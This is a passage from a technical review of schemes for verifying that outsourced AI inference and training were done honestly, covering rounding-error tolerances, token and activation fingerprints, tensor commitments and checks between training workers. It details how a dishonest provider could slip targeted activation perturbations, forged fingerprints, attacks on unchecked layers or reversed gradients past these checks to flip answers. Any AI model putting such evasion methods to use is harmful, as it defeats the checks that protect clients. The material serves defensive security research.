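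*ŝ*ₖ = (*ŝ*ₖ₋₁ + *x*ₖ)(1 + δₖ)

Written out for three terms, this gives

*ŝ*₃ = *x*₁(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + *x*₂(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + *x*₃(1 + δ₃)

Each number picks up one factor for every addition it passes through. In a sum of *n* terms, that is at most *n* − 1 factors, whatever order the GPU adds them in. The product of these factors is furthest from 1 when every rounding error is as large as possible and all have the same sign. Even then, it differs from 1 by no more than

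γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)

The worst-case bound on the error of the whole sum *s* follows directly:

|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ γ · (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|)

Real rounding errors almost never line up like this. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, treated them as independent random numbers with an average of zero. Some are then positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of additions. In the bound above, Yao and colleagues accordingly replace γ with

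γ′ = exp(λ√(*n* − 1) *u* + (*n* − 1)*u*² / (1 − *u*)) − 1 ≈ λ√(*n* − 1) *u*

The parameter λ sets the minimum probability that the bound holds, which is 1 − 2 exp(−λ²(1 − *u*)²/2). For λ = 4, the value in TAO, this is 99.93%.

For a sum of 4,096 terms in float32, where *u* is 5.96 × 10⁻⁸:

- **Worst case:** γ ≈ 4,095 × 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴
- **Probabilistic:** γ′ ≈ 4 × 64 × 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

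The probabilistic bound is 16 times as tight. Both bounds are multiplied by the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be far larger than the sum itself. If half of the 4,096 terms are about 1 and half are about -1, they nearly cancel, but their absolute values add up to about 4,096. The worst-case bound then allows an error of about 1, and the probabilistic bound allows about 0.06.

The true error would be smaller still. Higham and Mary showed in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* that for random data with an average of zero, the error is a moderate multiple of *u* times the sum of the absolute values, however many terms there are. In this example, *u* times 4,096 is about 0.0002. Activations aren't random data, but sums inside a network mix positive and negative terms, which is why Yao and colleagues expected even the probabilistic bound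 to be loose.

Honest work can also exceed the probabilistic bound, which it cannot do with the worst-case bound. Rounding errors are not truly independent, since a computation may, for instance, repeat the same pair of numbers and so repeat the same error. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (Ipsen and Zhou, 2019) found that a bound based on independence stopped holding for very long sums of non-negative numbers. Softmax contains a sum of that kind, because exponentials are always positive. The confidence level also applies to each sum separately. An output with a million entries could have about 670 outside their bounds without contradicting a 99.93% guarantee, but TAO's theoretical check fails a provider if even one entry is outside its bound. In practice, the bound is loose enough to protect an honest provider.

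Both formulas depend on a high-precision number format. If a machine kept its running totals in bfloat16, the worst-case formula would no longer apply beyond 256 terms, where (*n* − 1)*u* reaches 1. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, note that developers usually store the inputs of a matrix product in a low-precision format but accumulate the sums in a higher-precision one. Yao and colleagues ran everything in float32. Other experiments did not measure activation perturbations at several precisions until March 2026.

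### Bounds for a whole operator

An operator such as softmax involves several consecutive steps. At each step, TAO multiplies the error inherited from earlier steps by how strongly the step responds to it, then adds the new rounding error. Yao and colleagues wrote such rules for 36 kinds of operator.

To compute a softmax over two scores, 2 and 0, the computer first subtracts the larger score from both to avoid huge numbers, which gives 0 and −2. It then takes their exponentials (1 and 0.135), adds them (1.135), and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. TAO's rule allows an error of 4*u* for the subtraction 2 − 2, although the result is exactly zero. After the remaining steps, with the worst-case formula used for the sum, the allowance for the larger probability reaches about 12*u*, or 7 × 10⁻⁷, while rounding could actually cause an error of about 2*u*.

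Yao and colleagues bound rounding error only within individual operators. They argue that carrying the bounds through a whole deep network would be impractical because the allowances would accumulate at every step, so they rely on the dispute procedure to isolate one operator.

### Percentile profiles from four types of GPU

To set the measured thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 ordinary inputs, using four types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 6000). They compared every pair of GPUs at every operator on each input, for 300 comparisons per operator. In each comparison, they calculated the absolute and relative difference for every entry and recorded these differences at 23 percentiles, from the smallest to the largest. They kept the highest value at each percentile and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3.

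A percentile profile restricts how a provider can distribute its changes. Suppose the thresholds for some operator are 10⁻⁷ at the median, 10⁻⁶ at the 99th percentile and 10⁻⁵ for the largest difference. A provider that shifts every entry by 5 × 10⁻⁷ fails at the median, although each change is far below the maximum. One that shifts only 2% of the entries, by 5 × 10⁻⁶ each, fails at the 99th percentile. The theoretical bounds treat each entry separately, so they let a provider shift every entry to its limit at once. In June 2026, Su and colleagues applied similar profiles to gradients.

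For the two language models tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. In BERT-large, an older model that classifies text, 80% of operators had average measured errors of at most 10⁻⁶, while the theoretical bound was most often around 10⁻³. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion weights, the measured errors were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, compared with bounds of 10⁻³ to 10⁻². In ResNet-152, which classifies images, the measured errors and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵.

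Measured thresholds depend on the sample used to set them. Yao and colleagues checked that 50 inputs were enough by testing how much the profiles changed as they added inputs, and reported shifts of a few percent for most operators. But they tested running medians at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, whereas the thresholds come from the highest values seen, which stabilize more slowly. The safety factor has to cover that difference. It seems to do so for ordinary inputs, because the full procedure raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

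Thresholds measured on ordinary inputs may not hold for unusual ones. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) describes how to optimise an input to maximise the rounding error throughout a model. A hostile client might use such an input to make an honest provider fail the check. A new GPU or software version can also change the rounding enough to make old thresholds invalid, so the model's owner has to measure them again whenever providers adopt one.

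### The attack test

In the test by Yao and colleagues, the simulated provider knew the weights, the input, the thresholds and how a dispute would divide the model. It could change the outputs of many operators at once, as long as each change stayed within that operator's limit. It used projected gradient descent to search for the most harmful combination of changes.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a classifier scores every class. The model's answer is the option with the highest score. An attack succeeded if it raised the score of a chosen wrong answer above that of the original answer while keeping every change within its limit. For Qwen3-8B, the input was the first tenth of a web page, and the attacker tried to change the next token. For the other two models, the attacker tried to make them misclassify a text or an image.

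Some wrong answers are much easier to reach than others. For each input, the researchers ranked the possible wrong answers by how far they trailed the original answer, divided the ranking into fifths, and picked one target at random from each fifth. They made 2,500 attempts per model against the theoretical bounds (500 inputs) and 1,250 against the measured thresholds (250 inputs).

The table gives the highest success rate in any fifth and the average share of the gap between the two scores that failed attacks closed. The ranges span the values for the different fifths, and the measured thresholds include the safety factor of 3.

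| Model | Limits | Highest success rate | Gap closed by failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Worst-case | 58.6% | 84–94% |
| | Probabilistic | 0% | 5.6–8.9% |
| | Measured | 0% | 0.5–0.8% |
| ResNet-152 | Worst-case | 0% | 29–34% |
| | Probabilistic | 0% | 5.7–6.7% |
| | Measured | 0% | 10–12% |
| Qwen3-8B | Worst-case | 12.6% | 89–98% |
| | Probabilistic | 2.4% | 33–40% |
| | Measured | 0% | 8.9–11% |

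Under the worst-case bounds, the attacker could often make BERT-large give a wrong answer that the attacker had chosen. Even in the hardest fifth of cases, the attack succeeded 14.6% of the time. The failed attempts came close, which suggests that a slightly better attack program would have succeeded more often.

The probabilistic bounds stopped every attack on BERT-large and ResNet-152, but 38 of the 2,500 attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded. When Yao and colleagues halved these bounds as an experiment, 12 attempts still succeeded.

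No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds. In their summary, Yao and colleagues report that failed attacks made less than 10% progress on ResNet-152 and Qwen3-8B, but their detailed results reach 12% and 11% at the full safety factor. For ResNet-152, the measured thresholds were looser than the probabilistic bounds. Measurement helps most for the two language models, where the theoretical bounds are loosest.

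### How a sound bound can be unsafe

The worst-case bound is sound, meaning that no correctly rounded result can fall outside it, so it protects honest providers from false accusations. But it doesn't limit the harm a dishonest provider can do inside the bound, because that harm depends on how the rest of the model responds.

The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which thousands of rounding errors all have the maximum size and the same sign. Rounding on honest hardware uses almost none of this allowance, but a dishonest provider can use all of it by adding a number of its choice to each entry, up to the limit. In BERT-large, the allowance was roughly a thousand times as large as the error from honest rounding.

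A related gap had already affected programs that try to prove a network robust, meaning that no small change to an image can alter its classification. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found small changes that altered the classification of images for which such a program had ruled this out. The program treated the network's arithmetic as almost exact, while the real network rounded. According to Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, all the leading programs still fail to guarantee how a deployed network behaves. Those cases involve altered inputs and wrongly modelled rounding, whereas TAO's worst-case bound fails to protect the client even though TAO models the rounding correctly.

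### Honest and deliberate errors in deep networks

Yao and colleagues found that errors did not compound from layer to layer. The average difference between GPUs stayed roughly level from the first operators to the last, apart from isolated spikes. If each layer had amplified the errors from the layer before, a deep model would have needed very loose thresholds near its output. An amplification of 1.5 per layer would multiply an early error by about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 layers.

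*TTrace* (2025), a paper on a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, offers an explanation for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It proves that a transformer layer with fresh random weights very probably amplifies a small change by a factor only slightly above 1. At 1.01 per layer, an error would grow less than threefold over 100 layers. Each layer also adds its own rounding error, so the total should grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In a bfloat16 test with up to 128 layers, the expected error did rise gradually, unlike the flat profile that Yao and colleagues measured in float32.

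Budzinskiy and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by analyzing the worst case. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. They find that rounding error depends on the size of the weights and how quickly this total grows. If the total grows from layer to layer, an error of fixed size becomes smaller relative to it.

These explanations apply to rounding errors, but not to changes a provider chooses in order to produce a particular wrong answer. In the easiest fifth of attacks on Qwen3-8B, the failed attempts still narrowed the gap between the two scores by 2.05 on average, over 100,000 times the typical honest difference at a single operator. This is partly because the thresholds follow the largest honest differences, not the typical ones. But the result also shows that deliberate changes can build up even in a network where rounding errors don't.

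### How to read a zero success rate

If an attack succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of 1,250 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/1,250, or 0.24%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *N* independent attempts without a success, the true success rate is probably below 3/*N*. By the same rule, 1,000 honest runs without a false alarm are consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 0.3%.

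The 1,250 attempts were not fully independent, because five targets shared each input. If an attempt fails for one target, attempts on the same input may fail for the other four for the same reason. If all five attempts on each input succeed or fail together, there are only 250 independent observations, and the limit rises to 1.2%. The true limit lies between 0.24% and 1.2%. At a rate of 0.24%, a service that answers a million requests a day could have 2,400 vulnerable answers, and a provider that wants to change one particular answer may need only that answer to be vulnerable.

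The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, but a provider might choose easier targets. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the easiest fifth contains about 30,000, and a random pick from that group will almost never be the runner-up. Indeed, the average target in the easiest fifth began about 18 points behind the original token, which means the original was more than 60 million times as likely under the model.

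A real provider would often need a much smaller shift. In the near-tie between "know" and "have" that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the gap was never more than about 0.12. If the insurer's model favours rejecting a claim by 60% to 40%, the gap is 0.4. The average shift of 2.05 that the measured thresholds allowed would overturn a lead of almost eight to one. A shift towards the runner-up might be smaller, since the scores of similar words tend to rise and fall together. Still, the measured thresholds seem to protect confident answers from Qwen3-8B much better than close ones. BERT-large looks safer, because the same thresholds let attackers move its scores by only about 0.06.

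Yao and colleagues propose breaking near-ties with a rule that the parties fix in advance, such as choosing the alphabetically first candidate. Honest machines would then agree on the answer even when their scores differ slightly. But the rule needs a threshold for what counts as a tie, and a provider could shift a candidate's score just across it. A threshold wide enough to cover a shift of 2 would treat two candidates as tied even when one is seven times as likely as the other, which would make many ordinary answers worse.

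Exact recomputation would settle borderline cases without such a rule. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

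## November 2025 to March 2026: Checks that see only outputs, late layers or messages between workers

In a dispute, TAO's verifier can examine any operator in the model, which leaves a provider little room to tamper but requires separate thresholds for every operator. Less demanding checks look at only one part of the computation: the output text, a summary of the last layer, or the messages between machines. A provider can then make changes that don't show up in that part.

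### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so two honest runs can produce different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this variation by giving the provider and the verifier the same random seed. The sampler adds a random number to each candidate token's logit and chooses the token with the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so both sides choose the same token unless their logits differ.

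The verifier feeds the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it token by token. At each position, it calculates a score:

δ = (ℓ[*v*] + *T* · *g*[*v*]) − (ℓ[*c*] + *T* · *g*[*c*])

Here *c* is the token the provider returned, *v* is the token the verifier would have chosen, ℓ holds the verifier's logits, *g* holds the random numbers, and *T* is the temperature, which scales the randomness. If the tokens match, the score is zero.

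Suppose the insurer's model gives "reject" a logit of 1.4 and "approve" a logit of 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the seed adds 0.5 to "reject" and 0.2 to "approve", so "reject" has the higher total, 1.9 against 1.2. A provider that returned "approve" would get a score of 0.7 (1.9 − 1.2). As in training, the client should choose the seed so that the provider cannot rig it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts. For the two models with 8 billion weights, about 99% of honest tokens matched the verifier's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, between 95% and 98% matched when the provider's hardware or software differed from the verifier's.

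They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that the check scores a random dishonest batch of tokens higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC exceeded 0.999 at 300 tokens. A verifier that must avoid false accusations needs more tokens. The table, also for Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

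| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Detection takes this many tokens because even the 4-bit models produced the same token as the verifier 92% to 93% of the time, and a matching token provides no evidence. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal even the change in temperature.

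The results also depend on which setups count as honest. One widely used software library, running Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision, produced discrepancies as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest baseline and argue that users must decide whether to accept such differences.

They also audited five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B, always requesting the most probable token so that no shared seed was needed. Groq's scores were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit format it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of audit by running the proper model only when a request asks for the most probable token.

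### One changed token

Karvonen and colleagues did not test a provider that changes one chosen token, but their data on honest runs allow an estimate of what the verifier would see.

Their usual detector averages the scores in a batch. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, one forced "approve" with a score of 0.7 raises the average by 0.00007. Honest scores for Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of 0.04. If those scores are independent, the average of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.0004, so the detector could not distinguish the forced token's effect from normal variation.

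A verifier could look at individual scores instead. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 honest tokens from Qwen3-8B scored 0.7 or more, so roughly 1% to 10% of honest 100-token answers would contain such a score. If the insurer checks only the word that states the decision, a score of 0.7 is rare enough to justify a complaint. The same score would be much weaker evidence if the model were Qwen3-30B-A3B running on a different type of GPU from the verifier's, where about 1 in 100 honest tokens scored above 0.6.

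Activation perturbations would be hard to distinguish from honest noise this way. The average shift of 2.05 that TAO's measured thresholds allowed on Qwen3-8B could produce a score of up to about 2, which roughly 1 in 10,000 honest tokens from that model also reach. Changing the choice between more closely matched tokens would leave even less evidence.

The closest experiment simulated a software bug. For a random 1% of tokens, the sampler picked randomly between the two most likely tokens, regardless of their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal the bug, but a detector that counted only the most extreme scores found it reliably in batches of 10,000 tokens. Each batch contained about 100 random picks, whereas a provider that wants one claim approved may need to change only one token.

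### Fingerprints of the last layer

Activations reveal more than tokens do, because they differ even when the chosen token stays the same. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a fingerprint of the last layer's activations with its answer. The fingerprint records the 128 largest values and their positions in about 8 bytes per token. The verifier reruns the model on the provider's text and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small differences.

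Karvonen and colleagues propose another fingerprint, made by multiplying the activations by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The distance between two reduced vectors approximates the distance between the originals. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B perfectly from 4 tokens, and the 8-bit cache almost perfectly from 16.

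Such fingerprints are good at exposing a provider that saves money with a cheaper model, since producing the right fingerprint requires running the right model anyway. But a saboteur may be willing to run the right model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the genuine model over that text, and send a perfect fingerprint. The insurer's provider could write "approve" itself, and the verifier would find only ordinary rounding error, because the fingerprint shows what the model computes when it reads the text, not whether the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the tokens in critical applications.

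### Changes in earlier layers

A last-layer fingerprint can also miss changes that the provider makes earlier in the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, February 2026) reported that TOPLOC missed some changes that preserve the activations it records, such as noise in early layers, simplified weight matrices and small edits to the prompt. TOPLOC's fingerprint covers only 128 of the thousands of values in the last layer, and the rest also influence the output.

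In their own scheme, the provider commits to the model's intermediate state after every block of layers. The commitment works like a hash, but it lets the provider prove the value of a single entry without revealing the others. After the provider commits, the verifier picks some layers and requests entries from them. It recomputes each entry from the public weights and the proven inputs, and accepts the provider's value if the two differ by no more than a tolerance.

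On LLaMA2-13B, this added 0.97% to inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, which needed no GPU. TOPLOC's verifier used 71 GB of GPU memory because it had to rerun the model. The table gives detection rates for three ways a provider might save computation.

| Change | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped layers | 97% | 99% |
| Simplified (low-rank) weights | 73% | 92% |
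| 4-bit weights | 62% | 90% |

Across the main tests, TensorCommitments detected 96% of attacks and TOPLOC detected 83%. In a separate set of attacks, TensorCommitments improved median detection by 12% for injected noise and 48% for edited prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantisation from TOPLOC's fingerprints within a few tokens, which seems to conflict with TOPLOC's 62% for 4-bit weights. But they trained a classifier for each setup, while TOPLOC uses one fixed threshold for all models, so the fingerprints may contain evidence of quantisation that the threshold misses.

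TensorCommitments has a tolerance of its own, and Baser and colleagues give a formula for its effect. Suppose the verifier selects a corrupted layer with probability *p*, a share ρ of that layer's entries are off by more than the tolerance, and the verifier samples *k* entries. The chance of catching the provider is then at least

*p* · [1 − (1 − ρ)*ᵏ*]

apart from a negligible chance that the provider breaks the cryptography. If *p* is 0.5, ρ is 1% and *k* is 100, this comes to about 32%. If the provider keeps every change within the tolerance, ρ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing.

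The protection also depends on which layers the verifier checks. By default, it favours large layers whose weights suggest a strong influence on the output. Baser and colleagues tested a provider that knows this rule and tampers only with the other layers. Every attack escaped detection, but only 3.98% changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 19.82% of attacks escaped, and 10.62% both escaped and changed the output. The 3.98% figure is reassuring only if a provider cannot find more effective attacks on the unchecked layers.

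### Messages between untrusted workers

Some projects train a model on many machines that belong to different people. In pipeline parallelism, each machine, or worker, holds one stage of the model (a few consecutive layers). The workers pass activations forward from stage to stage and gradients back. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted verifiers between the stages to inspect these messages.

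They assume that malicious workers want to disrupt the training and can send any values. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches of text, and fewer than half the workers at any stage are malicious. Honest workers run the first and last stages. At first, attackers act independently, but later tests let some of them coordinate.

SENTINEL does not recompute anything. Duplicating every worker's job would catch all the attacks but halve the speed of training. Instead, each verifier keeps a moving average of the messages it sees:

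*m*ₜ = β*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*h*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ is the average message from all copies of the stage at step *t*, and β, which is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, determines how slowly the moving average changes. The verifier compares each new message with the moving average in four ways, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

Honest messages also differ from the average, so the verifier estimates how much deviation is normal. It takes the median deviation over recent steps and flags a message whose deviation is more than *k* times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) from that median. Suppose the median is 0.50 and the middle half runs from 0.48 to 0.52. With the conventional *k* of 1.5, the verifier flags anything more than 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 from the median, so below 0.44 or above 0.56. SENTINEL adjusts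 *k* during training to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%. It bans a worker after five violations or a single extreme one, but a long clean record gradually cancels earlier violations.

This tolerance is much looser than one for rounding error. A replay compares two calculations on the same data, but SENTINEL compares a worker's message with an average over different texts. Its threshold has to allow for normal variation between texts, so a malicious worker can hide changes that a replay would expose.

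### How one corrupted message spreads

A corrupted activation becomes the input to the next stage, so every later stage computes from false values. The error then changes the loss and the gradients that return through all the stages, including those before the attacker. A corrupted gradient does less damage because it reaches only the earlier stages. Copies of the same stage share their weights, so the damage also reaches workers that never handled the corrupted message.

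Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that an error can grow as it passes from stage to stage and cross the threshold only several stages later, where a verifier may blame an honest worker. When one of SENTINEL's verifiers flags a message, it therefore alerts the others. The verifiers after it stop counting violations for that batch, and the stages receive stored average gradients in place of the contaminated ones.

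### What the statistical check caught and missed

In the main tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Only honest workers took part in the first 1,000 of the 5,000 steps, so the verifiers could learn what was normal. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82 (lower is better).

| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
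|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Attacks that would have ruined the training were easy to catch, but attackers who reversed every gradient escaped detection completely. This is probably because a gradient from one batch is mostly noise around a small average, so the reversed gradient is almost as close to that average as the original.

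SENTINEL also detected an attacker that knew the method and kept its own moving average to imitate normal messages. When 37.5% of the workers were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, it caught 87% to 92% of them on three datasets. In a model with 4 billion weights, it caught 69%, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and prove a version of this for a fixed threshold. If attackers stay below the threshold, training still settles near a point where the loss stops improving, at a distance proportional to the threshold. This limits how much attackers can damage the model's general performance but does not rule out backdoors, which the paper lists among the threats SENTINEL does not address.

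### When honest rounding changes the answer

Even a check with a tolerance barely above rounding error can accept a harmful model. In January 2026, researchers showed that someone can alter a model so that ordinary differences between types of GPU change its prediction.

A replay on a different type of GPU could therefore match the provider's record as closely as honest hardware allows and still give the opposite answer. A small numerical difference between honest runs doesn't prove that a model behaves harmlessly. Matching hashes and replays would not expose the alteration, just as they would not expose any backdoor already in the base model, so the insurer would also need to test the model on the type of GPU that will handle its claims.

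## March 2026: Activation perturbations measured against rounding error at three precisions

Checks on tokens, last layers or messages leave part of the computation unexamined. Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, lets a verifier replay any part of the model, but the replay still needs a tolerance. In March 2026, they measured how much a dishonest provider could tamper within this tolerance. They looked for the smallest activation perturbations they could find that changed a model's answer, and compared these with the error from honest recomputation in three number formats. In bfloat16, the usual format for language models, the two often overlapped. In float32, honest error was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the overlap disappeared.

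### Blocks of layers and steps

AFTUNE divides a training run into a grid of blocks, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. By default, each block covers four layers and eight steps. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the test models, has 32 layers, so a run of 128 steps has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

The provider hashes the activations and gradients at the block edges every step, and hashes the weights and the training algorithm's running totals every eight steps.

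Saving the weights every eight steps would take a lot of storage, so by default the provider saves them only once every 64 steps. To check a block that starts between two saves, it retrains from the last saved copy up to the start of that block. The resulting weights must match the earlier hash exactly, which requires the same hardware and software as before. One of the test models, DINOv2-Giant, contains operations whose results can vary even between runs on the same machine, so AFTUNE puts those layers in their own blocks and saves their weights every eight steps.

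The provider cuts the tensor into chunks of 1,024 to 4,096 entries, hashes all the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of results. Hashing a tensor with millions of entries from beginning to end would delay training.

For inference, each request counts as a single step, so the grid becomes a single row of blocks.

### Replaying one block

Suppose the insurer sends a claim to a 32-layer model, and the provider records the activations after every fourth layer. After the provider sends its hashes, the insurer asks for a check of the second block, which covers layers 5 to 8. The recorded activations that enter this block are *a*₁, and those that leave it are *a*₂.

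1. The enclave loads the weights of layers 5 to 8, along with *a*₁ and *a*₂, and compares their hashes with the provider's commitments. If any hash differs, the provider fails.
2. It runs *a*₁ through the four layers and obtains its own output, *â*₂.
3. It accepts the block if the relative L2 error between *â*₂ and *a*₂ is no larger than the tolerance.

For a training block, the enclave also runs the recorded gradients backwards through the layers, updates the weights, and compares the results with the record. It repeats all of this for each of the eight steps.

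Suppose the provider runs the second block correctly but adds a perturbation δ to its output before the third block uses it. The provider hashes the altered output, so all the hashes match. The table shows the result of replaying each block, where *a*₃ is the correct output of layers 9 to 12 for the altered input.

| Block | Recorded input | Correct output | Recorded output | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
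| Layers 1–4 | The claim | *a*₁ | *a*₁ | Rounding error |
| Layers 5–8 | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₂ + δ | δ and rounding error |
| Layers 9–12 | *a*₂ + δ | *a*₃ | *a*₃ | Rounding error |

The perturbation appears only in the second block. Replays of later blocks start from the altered values, so those blocks all pass, including the one that produces the wrong answer, and an insurer that checked only the last block would miss the perturbation.

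Tampering in the middle of a block, say after layer 6, doesn't help the provider. In a single pass through the model, the second block passes only its output to layers 9 to 32, so a change inside the block can affect the answer only by altering that output, which the enclave checks.

Rounding error can partly hide a small perturbation. The two usually point in unrelated directions, so their lengths combine roughly like the short sides of a right triangle:

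difference² ≈ (rounding error)² + (perturbation)²

A perturbation half as large as the rounding error increases the total difference by 12%, and one of equal size increases it by 41%. A verifier whose tolerance allows for unusual honest runs could miss either.

### What anchors the hashes

If *a*₁ is false, a check of the second block will still pass, but a check of the first block, which produced *a*₁, will fail. A chain of such checks leads back to the client's data and the published hash of the base model. The provider publishes that hash before agreeing to any fine-tuning contract, so it cannot prepare a special base model for one client. For inference on a fine-tuned model, the weights must match the hash of the final weights from training.

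Activations pass from earlier layers to later ones and gradients pass the other way, so all the blocks for a given stretch of steps depend on one another. AFTUNE therefore requires the provider to commit to those blocks together.

If the client never checks a tampered block, the harm it caused remains. But the block's hashes are still fixed, so the verifier can use them as starting points for checking neighbouring blocks and can still detect tampering elsewhere. This does little to help the insurer if a single altered block was enough to approve a fraudulent claim.

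### The cost of recording and checking

Jin and colleagues trained and ran the models on NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and replayed blocks on Intel Xeon Gold 5520+ processors. They used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large.

The enclave had 16 GB of memory, so only ViT-Large, the smallest model, could train entirely inside it. Training on 2,048 images took 210.7 seconds there, compared with 6.8 seconds on a GPU.

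With the default blocks, recording increased Llama-3.1-8B's training time for 2,048 samples from 62.8 to 76.1 seconds, or 21%, and took 146 GB of storage. Checking one block took 48 seconds in the enclave, so checking all 128 one after another would take about 1.7 hours. Separate enclaves can check blocks in parallel without occupying the GPUs. With AdamW, a popular training algorithm that keeps two extra numbers for every weight, the recording overhead rose to 33% and the storage to 207 GB.

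One pass over the insurer's 100,000 old claims would produce about 7 TB of records, at 146 GB for every 2,048 samples. The provider can avoid keeping them all by sending the hashes for a finished part of the training, letting the client choose which blocks to check, and deleting the rest. It can also store only the hashes and rerun the entire training if the client asks for a check, which doubles the computation needed for training.

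Inference needs far less storage. The table shows the effect of recording in bfloat16 with the smallest and largest blocks in the test.

| Model | Layers per block | Time per request | Increase from recording | Storage per request | Enclave check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 391 ms | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 s |
| | 4 | 363 ms | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 389 ms | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
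| | 4 | 355 ms | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
| DINOv2-Giant | 1 | 331 ms | 24% | 8.60 MB | 4.6 s |
| | 4 | 296 ms | 11% | 2.56 MB | 5.3 s |
| ViT-Large | 1 | 266 ms | 25% | 3.00 MB | 4.5 s |
| | 4 | 241 ms | 14% | 1.06 MB | 5.4 s |

Larger blocks reduce the provider's overhead because there are fewer edges to hash and store, but each check takes longer.

### Measuring harmful changes and honest errors

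For the attack test, Jin and colleagues let a simulated provider alter the activations at every block edge at once. It used projected gradient descent to look for the smallest combined perturbation that changed the model's prediction. In the untargeted version, any wrong answer counted:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that argmaxᵢ *f*(*x* + δ)ᵢ ≠ argmaxᵢ *f*(*x*)ᵢ

Here *x* stands for the original activations, *f*(*x*)ᵢ is the model's score for option *i*, and argmax picks the option with the highest score. In the targeted version, the model had to choose a particular wrong answer *t*:

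minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that argmaxᵢ *f*(*x* + δ)ᵢ = *t*

The smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one, because any change that produces a chosen wrong answer also produces a wrong answer. If the insurer's model can only approve or reject, the two are the same, since there is only one wrong answer. For a language model with thousands of possible next tokens, producing a chosen token may take a much larger perturbation than producing the second-ranked one.

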